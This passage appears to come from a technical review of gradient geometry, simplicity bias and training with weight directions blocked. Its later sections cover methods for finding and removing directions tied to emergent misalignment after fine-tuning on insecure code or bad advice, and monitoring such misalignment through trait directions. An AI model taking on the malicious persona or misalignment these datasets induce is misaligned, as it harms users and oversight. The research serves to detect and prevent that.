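*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with OrthoGrad. It tracks the angle through which the weights turn during training. In six runs that grokked, the weights turned past about 47 degrees. In six others, the researchers froze either the length of the weight vector or the weight decay. The weights in those runs stopped turning at about 12 degrees, and the networks never grokked. OrthoGrad also holds the length nearly constant, yet its networks generalise.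 One possible explanation is that fixing the length stops the growth but leaves the output-scaling component in the gradient, where it can still affect how an optimiser such as Adam rescales the update.

### The directions of highest curvature

Another set of directions comes from the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. In a classifier with k classes, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the remaining directions form the bulk.

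Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that soon after training begins, nearly all of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. With ten classes, this subspace has ten dimensions out of thousands or millions. The effect appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet-18, and the subspace changed little over hundreds of steps. Since the first-order fall in the loss is η(g·g), they reasoned that descending with only the dominant part of g should work nearly as well, provided the linear approximation is valid.

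Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the idea on three small networks, two of which classified images and one the sentiment of sentences. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch, here 50 examples. Once the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length on a running average, they switched to one of two projected updates, recomputing the dominant subspace at every step for the first:

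- Dom-SGD kept only the dominant part. The loss stopped falling and, in the long run, rose slowly.
- Bulk-SGD removed the dominant part. The loss fell as fast as with the full gradient.

The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch. Training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

### Why the large component makes no progress

Song and colleagues compare the loss to a valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Random batches keep pushing the weights slightly up the walls, where the gradient points mostly back towards the floor. Progress, however, depends on moving along the floor.

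They illustrate this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.8% of its squared length lies along x. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175. Each batch also shifts the slope along x by 100y, which is 50 here, up or down with equal probability. With their learning rate of 0.0001, a step along x alone therefore moves x to either 0.004 or 0.014. The x part of the loss then averages 0.053, up slightly from 0.05, because the batch noise pushes x away from 0 by at least as much as the gradient pulls it back. A step along y lowers the loss by only 0.000025 on average, but these gains accumulate. After 20,000 steps along y alone, y has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.07.

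The first-order argument fails here because it leaves out the increase in loss caused by noise in a steep direction. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, proved a general version of this for quadratic losses. When the curvatures are unequal enough, there is a range of learning rates at which the dominant part of the step raises the expected loss and the bulk part lowers it.

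Song and colleagues also tested the role of noise by switching from random batches to the full dataset. The gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace quickly disappeared, then returned when they switched back. But the weights followed nearly the same path with either method. With larger learning rates, the alignment appears even without random batches, because the steps overshoot and the weights bounce between the walls of the loss valley. Dom-SGD's full-batch counterpart fails in that case too, as do the versions for momentum and Adam.

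### Later tests of the dominant and bulk parts

*BSFA* (2025) rescales the dominant and bulk parts separately instead of removing either. Rescaling the bulk part markedly affected training speed, while rescaling the dominant part had little effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same division when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

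The dominant part is still useful, however. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the experiment with different switch times. When they switched at step 30, Dom-SGD kept making progress until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD was slower during this early phase. Later switches reproduced the original result. But at larger learning rates Bulk-SGD often diverged, because the curvature kept rising instead of levelling off. In one small image classifier trained at a learning rate of 0.1, removing 20 directions from the start gave test accuracies of 20% to 33%, compared with 41% for ordinary SGD.

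Zakarin and Singh also varied the weight given to each part. Weighting the bulk part more gave a lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that weighted the dominant part relatively more. A component can therefore do little to reduce the training loss and still affect what kind of solution the network reaches.

High-curvature directions can also contain information about the task. In a trained ten-class classifier with 23.6 million weights, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) locates the information that distinguishes the classes in the nine highest-curvature directions in weight space. Moving the weights some distance along the remaining directions, called the bulk, barely changed the loss. This is compatible with Song's result, because the curvature of a trained network shows which weight changes would disturb its answers most, whereas Song's projected runs show which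 changes were still improving a network during training.

The word "bulk" can be misleading because *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses it for directions in which a change to the initial weights stays nearly the same size through training. Training restricted to these directions makes no progress unless the subspace is very large.

### Gradient size is not evidence of a feature

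The gradient's components along the weights and along high-curvature directions are both large. Moving along the weights lowers the loss only by making the network more confident in answers it already gives. The high-curvature component mostly corrects displacements that noise has just caused. A method that looks for features in the largest part of the gradient could select either component, though neither is a feature like a digit's shape or a political slant.

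A very small component of the gradient may matter a great deal. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) examines the part of the gradient outside the few main directions in which the weights move, which it reports is under 1% of the gradient's variance. Removing 1% of that part delayed grokking by about 37%, and with 10% removed, the model didn't grok within 60,000 steps. But removing 50% only delayed grokking, so the effect doesn't steadily grow with the amount removed, and the experiment can't establish what the small component contributes.

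The total change in the weights is a better guide than a single gradient, because back-and-forth movements cancel over time. In the valley example, the gradient points almost entirely along x, but Song and colleagues note that the main direction of the weights' path is close to y. They also cite earlier work in which researchers trained a small image network inside a 15-dimensional subspace taken from the path of its weights, without losing test accuracy.

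Output scaling doesn't cancel in this way, because it keeps pushing the weights outward at each step, and it may also account for much of the total change. A method that treats the largest singular direction of a weight change as the spurious factor therefore needs separate evidence of how that direction affects the model's behaviour.

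## Training in rounds with earlier directions blocked

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) treats the largest singular directions of a network's weights as the features the network relies on, and tests this assumption by blocking them. Yunis trains a network, stores its top directions, and trains a new network on the same data with those directions blocked. If they encoded the first network's solution, the second network should find a different solution. The method needs no second loss and no labels for the unwanted feature.

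He chose the top directions because of results from pruning experiments. In networks for image recognition, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling, he discarded half of the singular directions in every weight matrix except the last. The loss stayed close to that of the full network when he kept the stronger half, but not when he kept the weaker half.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to solve a problem with the easiest feature and ignore harder ones, even when these predict the answer just as well. Researchers call this simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is high for one class and low for the other, and six if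 the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature.

Part of the explanation is that the gradient shrinks once the model can solve the problem using the easy feature. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct answer. At the start of training p is about 0.5, so the slope is −0.5. Once the easy feature makes the correct logit 5 higher than the other, the slope is −0.007. The weights that respond to the harder feature then receive a gradient roughly 75 times smaller than at the start, because this slope multiplies every input.

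The bias can also reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one easy feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many harder features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on all the features used only the easy one and classified about 95% of the test examples correctly. When the researchers removed the easy feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%.

### The MNIST-CIFAR dataset

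To study the bias with images, Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in the first class combines a zero with a car, and every image in the second combines a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digit is much easier to use.

Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with a random one left their outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet the photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

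Several common remedies failed. Combining independently trained networks didn't help because each used the digit. Neither did adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to cause mistakes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that the bias persists with longer training on a similar dataset. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) adds a loss term for reconstructing the network's features from its output, to encourage the network to use the photographs too, and tests this on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR.

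### Removing directions from the input

The closest predecessor of the method in the thesis is OrthoP. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) apply it to small classifiers. They train one network, find the few input directions that dominate its first layer, remove those directions from every input, and train a second network on what is left. For idealised data with one easy feature, they prove that the first network depends only on that feature and the second only on the others.

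They also tested OrthoP on real photographs, using features from a large pretrained network as inputs. On a two-class image dataset, they measured how little the mistakes of two networks overlap, on a scale where 0% means one network's mistakes all recur in the other. The score was 3.9% for two independently trained networks and 21.2% for a network and its OrthoP successor. On MNIST-CIFAR, the score rose from zero to 5.6%, but with a spread of 7.9 points, so that result is unclear.

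### The projected training procedure

Yunis extends the idea to the hidden layers and repeats it many times:

1. Train a network normally until it converges.
2. Compute the SVD of each weight matrix and take the k = 3 input directions with the largest singular values.
3. Add these directions as columns to a matrix V, kept separately for each layer.
4. Reinitialise the weights and reset the optimiser.
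5. Train on the same data again, replacing each layer's gradient G with G(I − VVᵀ) and removing the same directions from the weights.
6. Return to step 2.

The MNIST-CIFAR network had four layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer. It trained for up to 50 rounds, typically with 2,000 passes through the data in each. Yunis left the last layer unrestricted because its rank is low. Gradient projection memory also blocks input directions. It takes them from the activations of earlier tasks, while this method takes them from the weights and repeats one task.

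Projecting the weights as well as the gradient makes the restriction stronger. A projected gradient alone would preserve whatever response to the blocked directions the random starting weights happened to have. With the weights projected too, WV = 0, and therefore

Wx = W(I − VVᵀ)x

The layer's output no longer depends on how much of a blocked direction the input contains. In the first layer, this has the same effect as subtracting the direction from the image, as OrthoP does. The new weights have no component along the old directions, so the columns of V stay orthogonal, as the projection formula requires.

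### The swap test

To find out which half of the image a network uses, Yunis replaces the digit with one from the other class and keeps the original label. A network that relies entirely on digits then gets nearly every answer wrong. He does the same with the photograph in a separate test.

In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error and swapping the photographs made almost no difference, so these networks depended wholly on the digits. In later rounds, the error with swapped digits fell below 50%, close to the ordinary validation error. The error with swapped photographs rose above 70% according to the thesis text, or to "60% and above" according to the figure caption. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but validation error rose as the networks came to depend on the photographs, which are harder to classify.

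The first layer's singular vectors show how this happened. In the first round, the top two were digit detectors. In the middle rounds, the networks used finer and finer detail in the digits, and they used the photographs only when little else was left. Blocking the first detectors didn't remove the digit feature, because the networks re-encoded it through other directions in each round until the useful ones ran out.

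MNIST-CIFAR is a favourable case for exhausting a feature this way. The digit is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture that always occupies the same part of the image, so at most 784 independent input directions can carry it. Fifty rounds can block 150 directions. Political slant is a less favourable case because it has no fixed position in a piece of writing.

The swap test can also miss a feature that the network uses, because it puts the two halves in conflict and records only which one the answer follows. If a network's score were twice the evidence from the digit plus the evidence from the photograph, and both were equally strong, swapping the photograph would never change the answer, even though the photograph contributes to the score.

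Yunis therefore looked inside the networks for information about the photographs. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell cars from trucks using activations from the middle layers of five networks at once. Its accuracy was 0.651 ± 0.005 for networks from early rounds and 0.693 ± 0.039 for networks from late rounds.

The increase of 0.042 is barely larger than the spread in the later figure, so it adds only weak support to the swap test. The early score is also well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although those networks didn't use the photographs to classify images. Hidden layers can pass on information that the output doesn't use. Yunis adds that the probe was nearly as powerful as the original network, which probably raised both scores.

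### Why flattening the gradient fails

Yunis also tried a version closer to OrthoGrad, which treats the gradient as one long vector. He flattened the gradient and the stored singular directions before projecting. With this version, the networks learned no new features and kept using the digits.

The flattened version blocks only input-output pairs, which restricts a layer far less than blocking input directions. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, blocking three pairs removes 3 of the 65,536 independent directions of weight change, while blocking three input directions removes 768.

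Orthogonality is then almost free. Suppose the first network detects a digit with the input pattern v and sends the result to hidden unit 1, so that its weight matrix is u₁vᵀ. A second network can send the same result to hidden unit 2, which gives u₂vᵀ. The dot product of the flattened matrices is

(u₁·u₂)(v·v) = 0

because u₁ and u₂ point to different units. The two networks nevertheless look for the same digit in the same pixels. Even with no constraint at all, two random vectors with 65,536 entries typically have a cosine of only about 1/256.

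Switching to the Muon optimiser, which gives relatively more of each update to the weaker singular directions, didn't make the network use the photographs either.

### Results on larger networks

Yunis next applied the procedure to ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, training it on ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's layers vary widely in size, so each round blocked the top directions that made up 5% of each layer's total singular-value mass, instead of a fixed three.

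After ten rounds, he combined the features of all ten networks and trained a linear probe on them to classify CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs with 100 classes. This out-of-distribution test measures whether the features are useful on data unlike the training data. He compared the projected networks with an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only in their random starting weights, and with a single network four times as wide.

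| Networks | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 0.251 ± 0.006 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.298 ± 0.004 |
| Projected ensemble | 0.304 ± 0.003 |

Both ensembles did much better than the wide network, but the projected ensemble scored only 0.006 higher than the ordinary one. The projected networks all started from the same weights, so blocking directions seems to have produced about as much variety as changing the random seed. CKA, a direct measure of similarity between the networks' activations, was also about the same for both ensembles. Yunis concludes that the later rounds very likely rediscovered the same features in a different arrangement.

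### Orthogonal weights with the same function

The simplest rearrangement is a permutation of hidden units. Suppose hidden unit 1 detects a zero, unit 2 responds to something irrelevant, and the next layer has weights (1, 0). Blocking that direction forces the same layer's weights in the next network to have the form (0, w). If training now builds the zero detector in unit 2, the weights (0, 1) produce the same output as before, although they are at right angles to (1, 0).

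A direction blocked in the first layer is the same image pattern for every network, because the pixels keep their positions. This may be why the method worked on MNIST-CIFAR. In a hidden layer, the units can be ordered differently from one network to the next, so a direction stored from one network may represent something else in another.

Yunis also describes vectors that share a few large entries and differ in many small ones. For example, let a and b both start with 1. Let the next 10,000 entries be 0.01 in a and −0.01 in b. Then

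a·b = 1 − 10,000 × 0.0001 = 0

yet both vectors give a response of 1 to an input whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in first place. He describes most of the original vector's entries as zero, but exact zeros would contribute nothing to the dot product and couldn't cancel the large entry. The small entries also make up half of each vector's squared length, so the two vectors behave alike only if the rest of the input has little effect.

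Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, had already warned that pushing weights apart doesn't guarantee different functions, because networks can be equivalent after their weights are permuted or rescaled. They compare input gradients instead, the slopes of a network's top score with respect to its input. For two networks g₁ and g₂ and an input h, their measure of similarity is

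∇g₁(h)·∇g₂(h)

They train many networks at once and add this quantity to the loss as a penalty for every pair of networks and every training example. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its input gradients, so reordering can't reduce the penalty.

They tested the method on images made of four blocks, each of which predicted the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 networks when only the named block predicted the label. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

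| Informative block | Ordinary training | Input-gradient penalty | Trained on that block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Each network typically specialised in one block. Someone still has to choose between them, and Teney and colleagues stress that the training data can't determine which network to use when every block predicts the label equally well. Training in rounds blocks whatever the network learned first, even if that is the wanted feature, and choosing a round also requires outside evidence.

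### Measuring similarity with CKA

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the activations of two networks on the same examples. Put one network's activations in a matrix X and the other's in Y, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and subtract the mean from every column. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the linear version as

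CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. An equivalent calculation starts with a table for each network that records how similar its activations are for every pair of examples. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, it stays the same if the activations are rotated or all multiplied by one number. Permuting the units is a special case of rotation in this sense, so it doesn't affect CKA either.

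Yunis prints the formula with XYᵀ in the numerator but gives each example its own row. In that form, the result would depend on the order of the units, and his argument about permutations relies on the standard version.

Two networks can have a high CKA and still use different features. On MNIST-CIFAR, one network could encode only the class of each image's digit, and another only the class of its photograph. The two classes always agree in the training set, so the networks' activations would match on every training image and their CKA would be 1. The swap test would distinguish them.

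### Penalising similarity directly

Since blocking weight directions hadn't made the larger networks more diverse, Yunis added CKA itself to the loss. For each batch, he picks one earlier network at random and computes its average CKA with the current network over several layers. Training then minimises

task loss + γ × average CKA

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. An ensemble of ResNet-18 networks trained this way reached a probe accuracy of 0.357 ± 0.003 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.298 for the ordinary ensemble. The thesis reports the best result from a search over layers and values of γ, which favours the new method somewhat, but the gain is far larger than the spread between runs.

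The penalty didn't help with language modelling. Yunis trained ensembles of six small language models on children's stories and measured their cross-entropy loss (lower is better) on Simple English Wikipedia. The loss was 7.68 ± 0.02 for ordinary ensembles and 7.69 ± 0.03 for those with the CKA penalty. Four variants of the penalty, including one that compared random low-dimensional projections of the activations, gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72.

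The penalty reduced the similarity between the language models' activations. But when Yunis applied CKA to the gradients of the prediction loss, he found them as similar as before. In the image classifiers, the gradients had also become less similar. He infers that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units. The first unit carries the same task signal in both, with a variance of 1, and the second carries noise with a variance of 100 that is unrelated across the networks. Their CKA is

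1 / (1 + 100²) ≈ 0.0001

If the next layer uses only the first unit, the two networks give identical outputs, so increasing irrelevant variation can lower CKA without changing the function.

Yunis then tried to make the predictions themselves differ, since models with different outputs must be different functions. In other runs, he gave extra weight to words that an earlier model had predicted badly or with high uncertainty. The best versions scored between 7.65 and 7.69, which was no clear improvement on the ordinary ensemble. He suspects that these losses can't distinguish new ways of predicting correctly from new mistakes.

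## How the direction to remove is found

Yunis blocked whatever each network had learned first, but to remove a particular habit from a language model, researchers need a direction that represents that habit and little else. They find such directions in four main ways.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled contrast | Examples with and without the trait | One direction in activation space |
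| Two descriptions of the speaker | A description of the trait and one of its opposite | A small subspace of activation space |
| Gradient encoder (GRADIEND) | Sentences in which the trait determines a word | One direction in weight space |
| SVD of a fine-tune | A completed ordinary fine-tune | An input-output pair for each weight matrix |

### Averaging labelled examples

The simplest method records a model's activations at one layer on examples that show the trait and on examples that don't. It averages each group and subtracts:

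d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages and the division gives d unit length.

The labels can come from instructions to the model. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede the user's message) asking for the trait and five asking for its opposite. They paired each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations just before the model began its answer, giving 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. To choose the layer, they added the directions to the activations at several layers and measured how much the answers changed.

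Labels can also come from a model's behaviour. For a comparison method called v-ref, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had a judge model sort a misaligned fine-tuned model's answers into aligned and misaligned ones, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This method requires a model that is already misaligned.

The average is a poor summary when the individual differences point in different directions, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their mean is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.32 with each of them. By the c² rule, projecting out the mean removes just 10% of each difference's squared length.

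The direction also depends on how the prompts are worded. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all their prompts, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original ones. The lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in a Qwen model. In that case, projecting out the new direction would remove only 42% of the original direction's squared length.

The directions for different traits also overlap. In all four models, the cosines between the directions for desirable traits, such as honesty, and those for undesirable traits, such as power-seeking, ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. Removing one direction in such a pair would therefore also remove 4% to 20% of the other's squared length.

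The mean difference d also reflects anything else that separates the two groups. If the misaligned answers are also shorter or concern different subjects, d partly encodes length or subject. Because d lies in activation space, it gives only an output direction for a weight gradient.

### Reading the same text under two descriptions

Nadaf avoids differences in the text by giving the model exactly the same answer twice. His method, contrastive teacher forcing, runs on an instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any further fine-tuning:

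1. Generate one answer to each question under a neutral system prompt.
2. Feed the model that answer after a prompt describing "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance".
3. Feed it the same answer after a prompt describing a careful and helpful writer.
4. Average the activations over the answer's tokens in each pass, and subtract.

In teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the tokens instead of letting the model choose them. A check of the token identifiers confirms that both passes contain the same answer, so the difference can't come from the answer's content.

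He did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, with 12 pairs of descriptions in each domain. He recorded 24 middle layers for each pair, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain, each with 5,120 entries. The top four singular directions of each domain's vectors form its rank-4 persona subspace. The four domains' subspaces overlap far more than random subspaces would.

Nadaf fixed the rank at four in advance. The stable rank of each collection, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, was between 2.0 and 2.3. A single direction would therefore have captured at most half of the squared differences. Part of this spread may come from pooling 24 layers, since a model can represent the same trait along somewhat different directions in different layers.

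The variety of the descriptions also affects the result. As a control, he extracted subspaces for writing style, at first using a single contrast between formal and casual language in every domain. That made the style subspace nearly rank one and nearly identical across domains, so he replaced the single contrast with 12 different ones.

The method has two main limits. The two system prompts differ in content and length, and some of that difference may persist in the activations over the answer. The procedure also shows only that the model encodes who is supposedly speaking, and showing that this encoding affects behaviour requires a separate intervention. Some caution is warranted because the subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, at an average cosine of 0.565, though removing that overlap didn't change the main training result.

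Someone must also think of the trait and describe it beforehand. This is easy for a trait like giving reckless advice, but nobody had predicted emergent misalignment before it appeared. The resulting direction is in activation space, as with a mean difference.

### Learning a direction from pairs of gradients

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) finds a direction in weight space directly. It starts from sentences in which the feature determines one word. For example, the model must predict the hidden pronoun in a sentence about Alice explaining a vision as best she could, with "she" as the factual target and "he" as the counterfactual one.

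Let g₊ be the gradient of the loss when the target is "she", and g₋ the gradient when it is "he". Each loss is the logarithm of the same softmax total minus the target's logit. The total cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, so if each target is a single token,

g₊ − g₋ = gradient of (z_he − z_she)

where z_he and z_she are the two logits. The difference contains only what would change the model's preference between the two pronouns in that sentence.

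A small encoder then compresses the factual gradient into one number, and a decoder tries to predict the difference from it:

h = tanh(w_e·g₊ + b_e)

g₊ − g₋ ≈ h w_d + b_d

The function tanh keeps h between −1 and 1. GRADIEND has three parameters for each model weight it covers, one in each of the vectors w_e, w_d and b_d. Training it on sentences about women and men pushes h towards opposite ends of its range, because the gradient difference points towards "he" in one case and "she" in the other.

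Drechsel and Herbold use the decoder to edit a model after training, by adding α(h w_d + b_d) to its weights. They tried 15 values of h and 16 values of the step size α. They don't use the decoder to restrict training, but w_d could serve as the direction d in the projection formula.

GRADIEND was tested on seven language models with up to three billion parameters. For gender, the correlation between h and the correct class averaged 0.98. Results were weaker where the target words split into several tokens. For Christian versus Muslim, the correlation was at least 0.98 in the five smaller models, but 0.79 and 0.71 in the two LLaMA models.

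The learned direction may also differ from its label. Encoders trained to separate Black from White often grouped text about Asian people with text about Black people, which suggests that they had learned to separate White from non-White. In *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), an encoder trained on positive and negative words separated those words clearly but separated unseen words less well.

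GRADIEND suits features that show in the choice of a word. A hostile persona or a political slant can affect a whole answer without showing in any particular word, in which case there is no obvious pair of targets to compare.

### Taking the largest part of a fine-tune

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues find a direction without labels or a description of the habit. They fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, compute the SVD of the weight change ΔW in each matrix that LoRA adapts, and keep the pair u₁v₁ᵀ with the largest singular value.

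The reasoning starts from how people build datasets. To produce the insecure-code data, its creators asked for vulnerabilities written as if by someone hiding malicious intent. The vulnerabilities vary, from database attacks to passwords written into the code, but the implied author stays the same. Over thousands of examples, the gradient for this implied author should accumulate in one direction, while the gradients for the various coding skills spread over many.

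The formal version splits the gradient of example i at one weight matrix into a spurious part and a task part,

gᵢ = gᵢˢ + gᵢᵀ

where the letters S and T are labels. It treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of these gradients over N examples, and makes three assumptions:

1. **The spurious part is coherent.** It equals αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ, with the same unit vectors u_S and v_S in every example. Only the positive strength αᵢ varies, with an average of ᾱ.
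2. **The task is complex.** The task part equals an average μ plus independent noise with mean zero. The average has r singular values of roughly equal size.
3. **The spurious part is surprising.** Its strength ᾱ is much greater than the size m of the average task gradient, where m is the square root of the sum of μ's squared entries. It also exceeds the noise left after averaging N examples.

The third assumption is based on the model's earlier training. A pretrained model can already write some code, so learning the task should produce moderate gradients. It hasn't learned to associate all code with a malicious author, and safety training has suppressed that persona, so learning this association should produce large gradients.

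### Theorem 1 and its proof

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 bounds how closely the top pair matches the spurious pair:

|u₁·u_S| |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (ᾱ√r) − noise

The noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the middle term doesn't shrink with more data. Each of the two cosines is at most 1, so a product near 1 means both are near 1.

The proof compares two estimates of the largest singular value. Dividing the summed gradient by N gives

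M = ᾱu_Sv_Sᵀ + μ + E

where E is the averaged noise, with largest singular value e. Because μ spreads its size over r equal singular values, none of them exceeds m/√r. The largest singular value σ₁ of M is the maximum of uᵀMv over all unit vectors u and v. Trying the spurious pair gives a lower bound:

σ₁ ≥ ᾱ − m/√r − e

The actual top pair u₁, v₁ reaches the maximum. Writing a for the product (u₁·u_S)(v₁·v_S), the spurious part contributes ᾱa to it, and the other parts add at most m/√r + e:

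σ₁ ≤ ᾱa + m/√r + e

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by ᾱ gives the theorem.

The table shows the guaranteed alignment for several cases, ignoring the noise.

| Task-to-spurious ratio m/ᾱ | Task rank r | Guaranteed alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

Even at an alignment of 0.92, blocking a pair removes only 85% of the spurious gradient's squared length, which leaves 39% of its length.

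### More than one spurious direction

The habit may need several directions, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the theorem to a spurious part of rank k. They give its k directions relative strengths that run from 1 down to s_k. The weakest direction must still stand out from the task, which they measure with

ε = m / (ᾱs_k√r) + noise

The sine of the largest angle between the true spurious subspace and the one found by SVD is then at most ε/(1 − ε), on both the input and output sides. The theorem identifies only the subspace as a whole, not what the individual directions in it mean.

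This version also gives a much stronger guarantee when k is 1. With a ratio of 0.2 and a task rank of 25, ε is 0.04 and both cosines are at least 0.999. Blocking the top pair would then leave at most 6% of the spurious gradient's length, compared with the 39% that Theorem 1 allows. But with a ratio of 1 and a task rank of 4, the extension guarantees nothing either.

The extension also predicts that the kth singular value is at least (1 − ε)/ε times as large as the next, so researchers can estimate k by finding the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values. For singular values of 7, 3, 2.5 and 2, the ratios are 2.3, 1.2 and 1.25, which suggests a rank of one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the largest ratio appears at the same place in many matrices, in different splits of the data or at nearby checkpoints. If it doesn't, they advise against using the theorem.

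### What the measured spectra imply

They measured the singular values in 196 matrices of a small Qwen model after two of their fine-tunes. After training on bad medical advice, the top singular value held 60.2% of the variance (the sum of squared singular values) and was on average 2.3 times as large as the second. After training on the politically skewed financial advice, the figures were 63.4% and 2.8 times. The later values declined smoothly, each 1.1 to 1.4 times the next. For the insecure-code model, they report a gap without giving the values, and note that blocking the top pair removed the misalignment while preserving most of the coding task.

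These gaps support the choice of rank one, but they are too small for the strong guarantee in the example. If ε were 0.04, the first singular value would be at least 24 times the second. A ratio of 2.3 implies that ε is at least 0.30. At best, Theorem 1 then guarantees an alignment of 0.39, and the extension guarantees a cosine of 0.90 on each side. For a ratio of 2.8, these figures are 0.47 and 0.93. The actual alignment may be better than the guarantee, and some matrices had larger gaps, with ratios of up to 7.

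The training procedure also differs from the theorem's model. ΔW is proportional to the sum of the examples' gradients only under plain gradient descent on the full matrix, and only if the gradients change little during training. These runs used the AdamW optimiser and LoRA with a rank of 16, which limited each weight change to 16 directions.

Nadaf's measurements cast some doubt on the third assumption. In the first update, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers almost as hard when it was presented as teaching material as when it was not. The teaching version should have pushed much less if the association with a malicious author supplied most of the gradient. Ordinary chat data pushed harder than either version, with a cosine of 0.023 compared with 0.019 for insecure code. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns one update to a model in which insecure code later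 caused little misalignment. The association could still dominate the accumulated change in a model that becomes more misaligned.

### Trait-space monitoring

Nghiem and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moves models mostly along one axis, though they measured activations. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment during training without repeatedly testing the model's behaviour. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far that average had moved along each of their seven trait directions.

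They fine-tuned four models on four datasets, with three random seeds each. In the seven trait coordinates, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the final movements of the 48 runs. Movement along this axis meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness, and more power-seeking. Some of the agreement between runs could have come from choosing seven related traits, so they repeated the analysis on the full activations. The top axis then accounted for between 36.9% and 77.9% of the variance, depending on the model.

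This resembles the large first singular value of ΔW, but it comes from comparing many runs, while the SVD decomposes the weight change of a single run. The axis also wasn't specific to misalignment. In the LLaMA and Gemma models, training on school mathematics moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far.

How far a model moved along the axis wasn't a reliable sign of misalignment either. Two LLaMA runs had moved almost equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In a more direct test, the researchers trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved the LLaMA model 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but no model trained on the harmless answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time.

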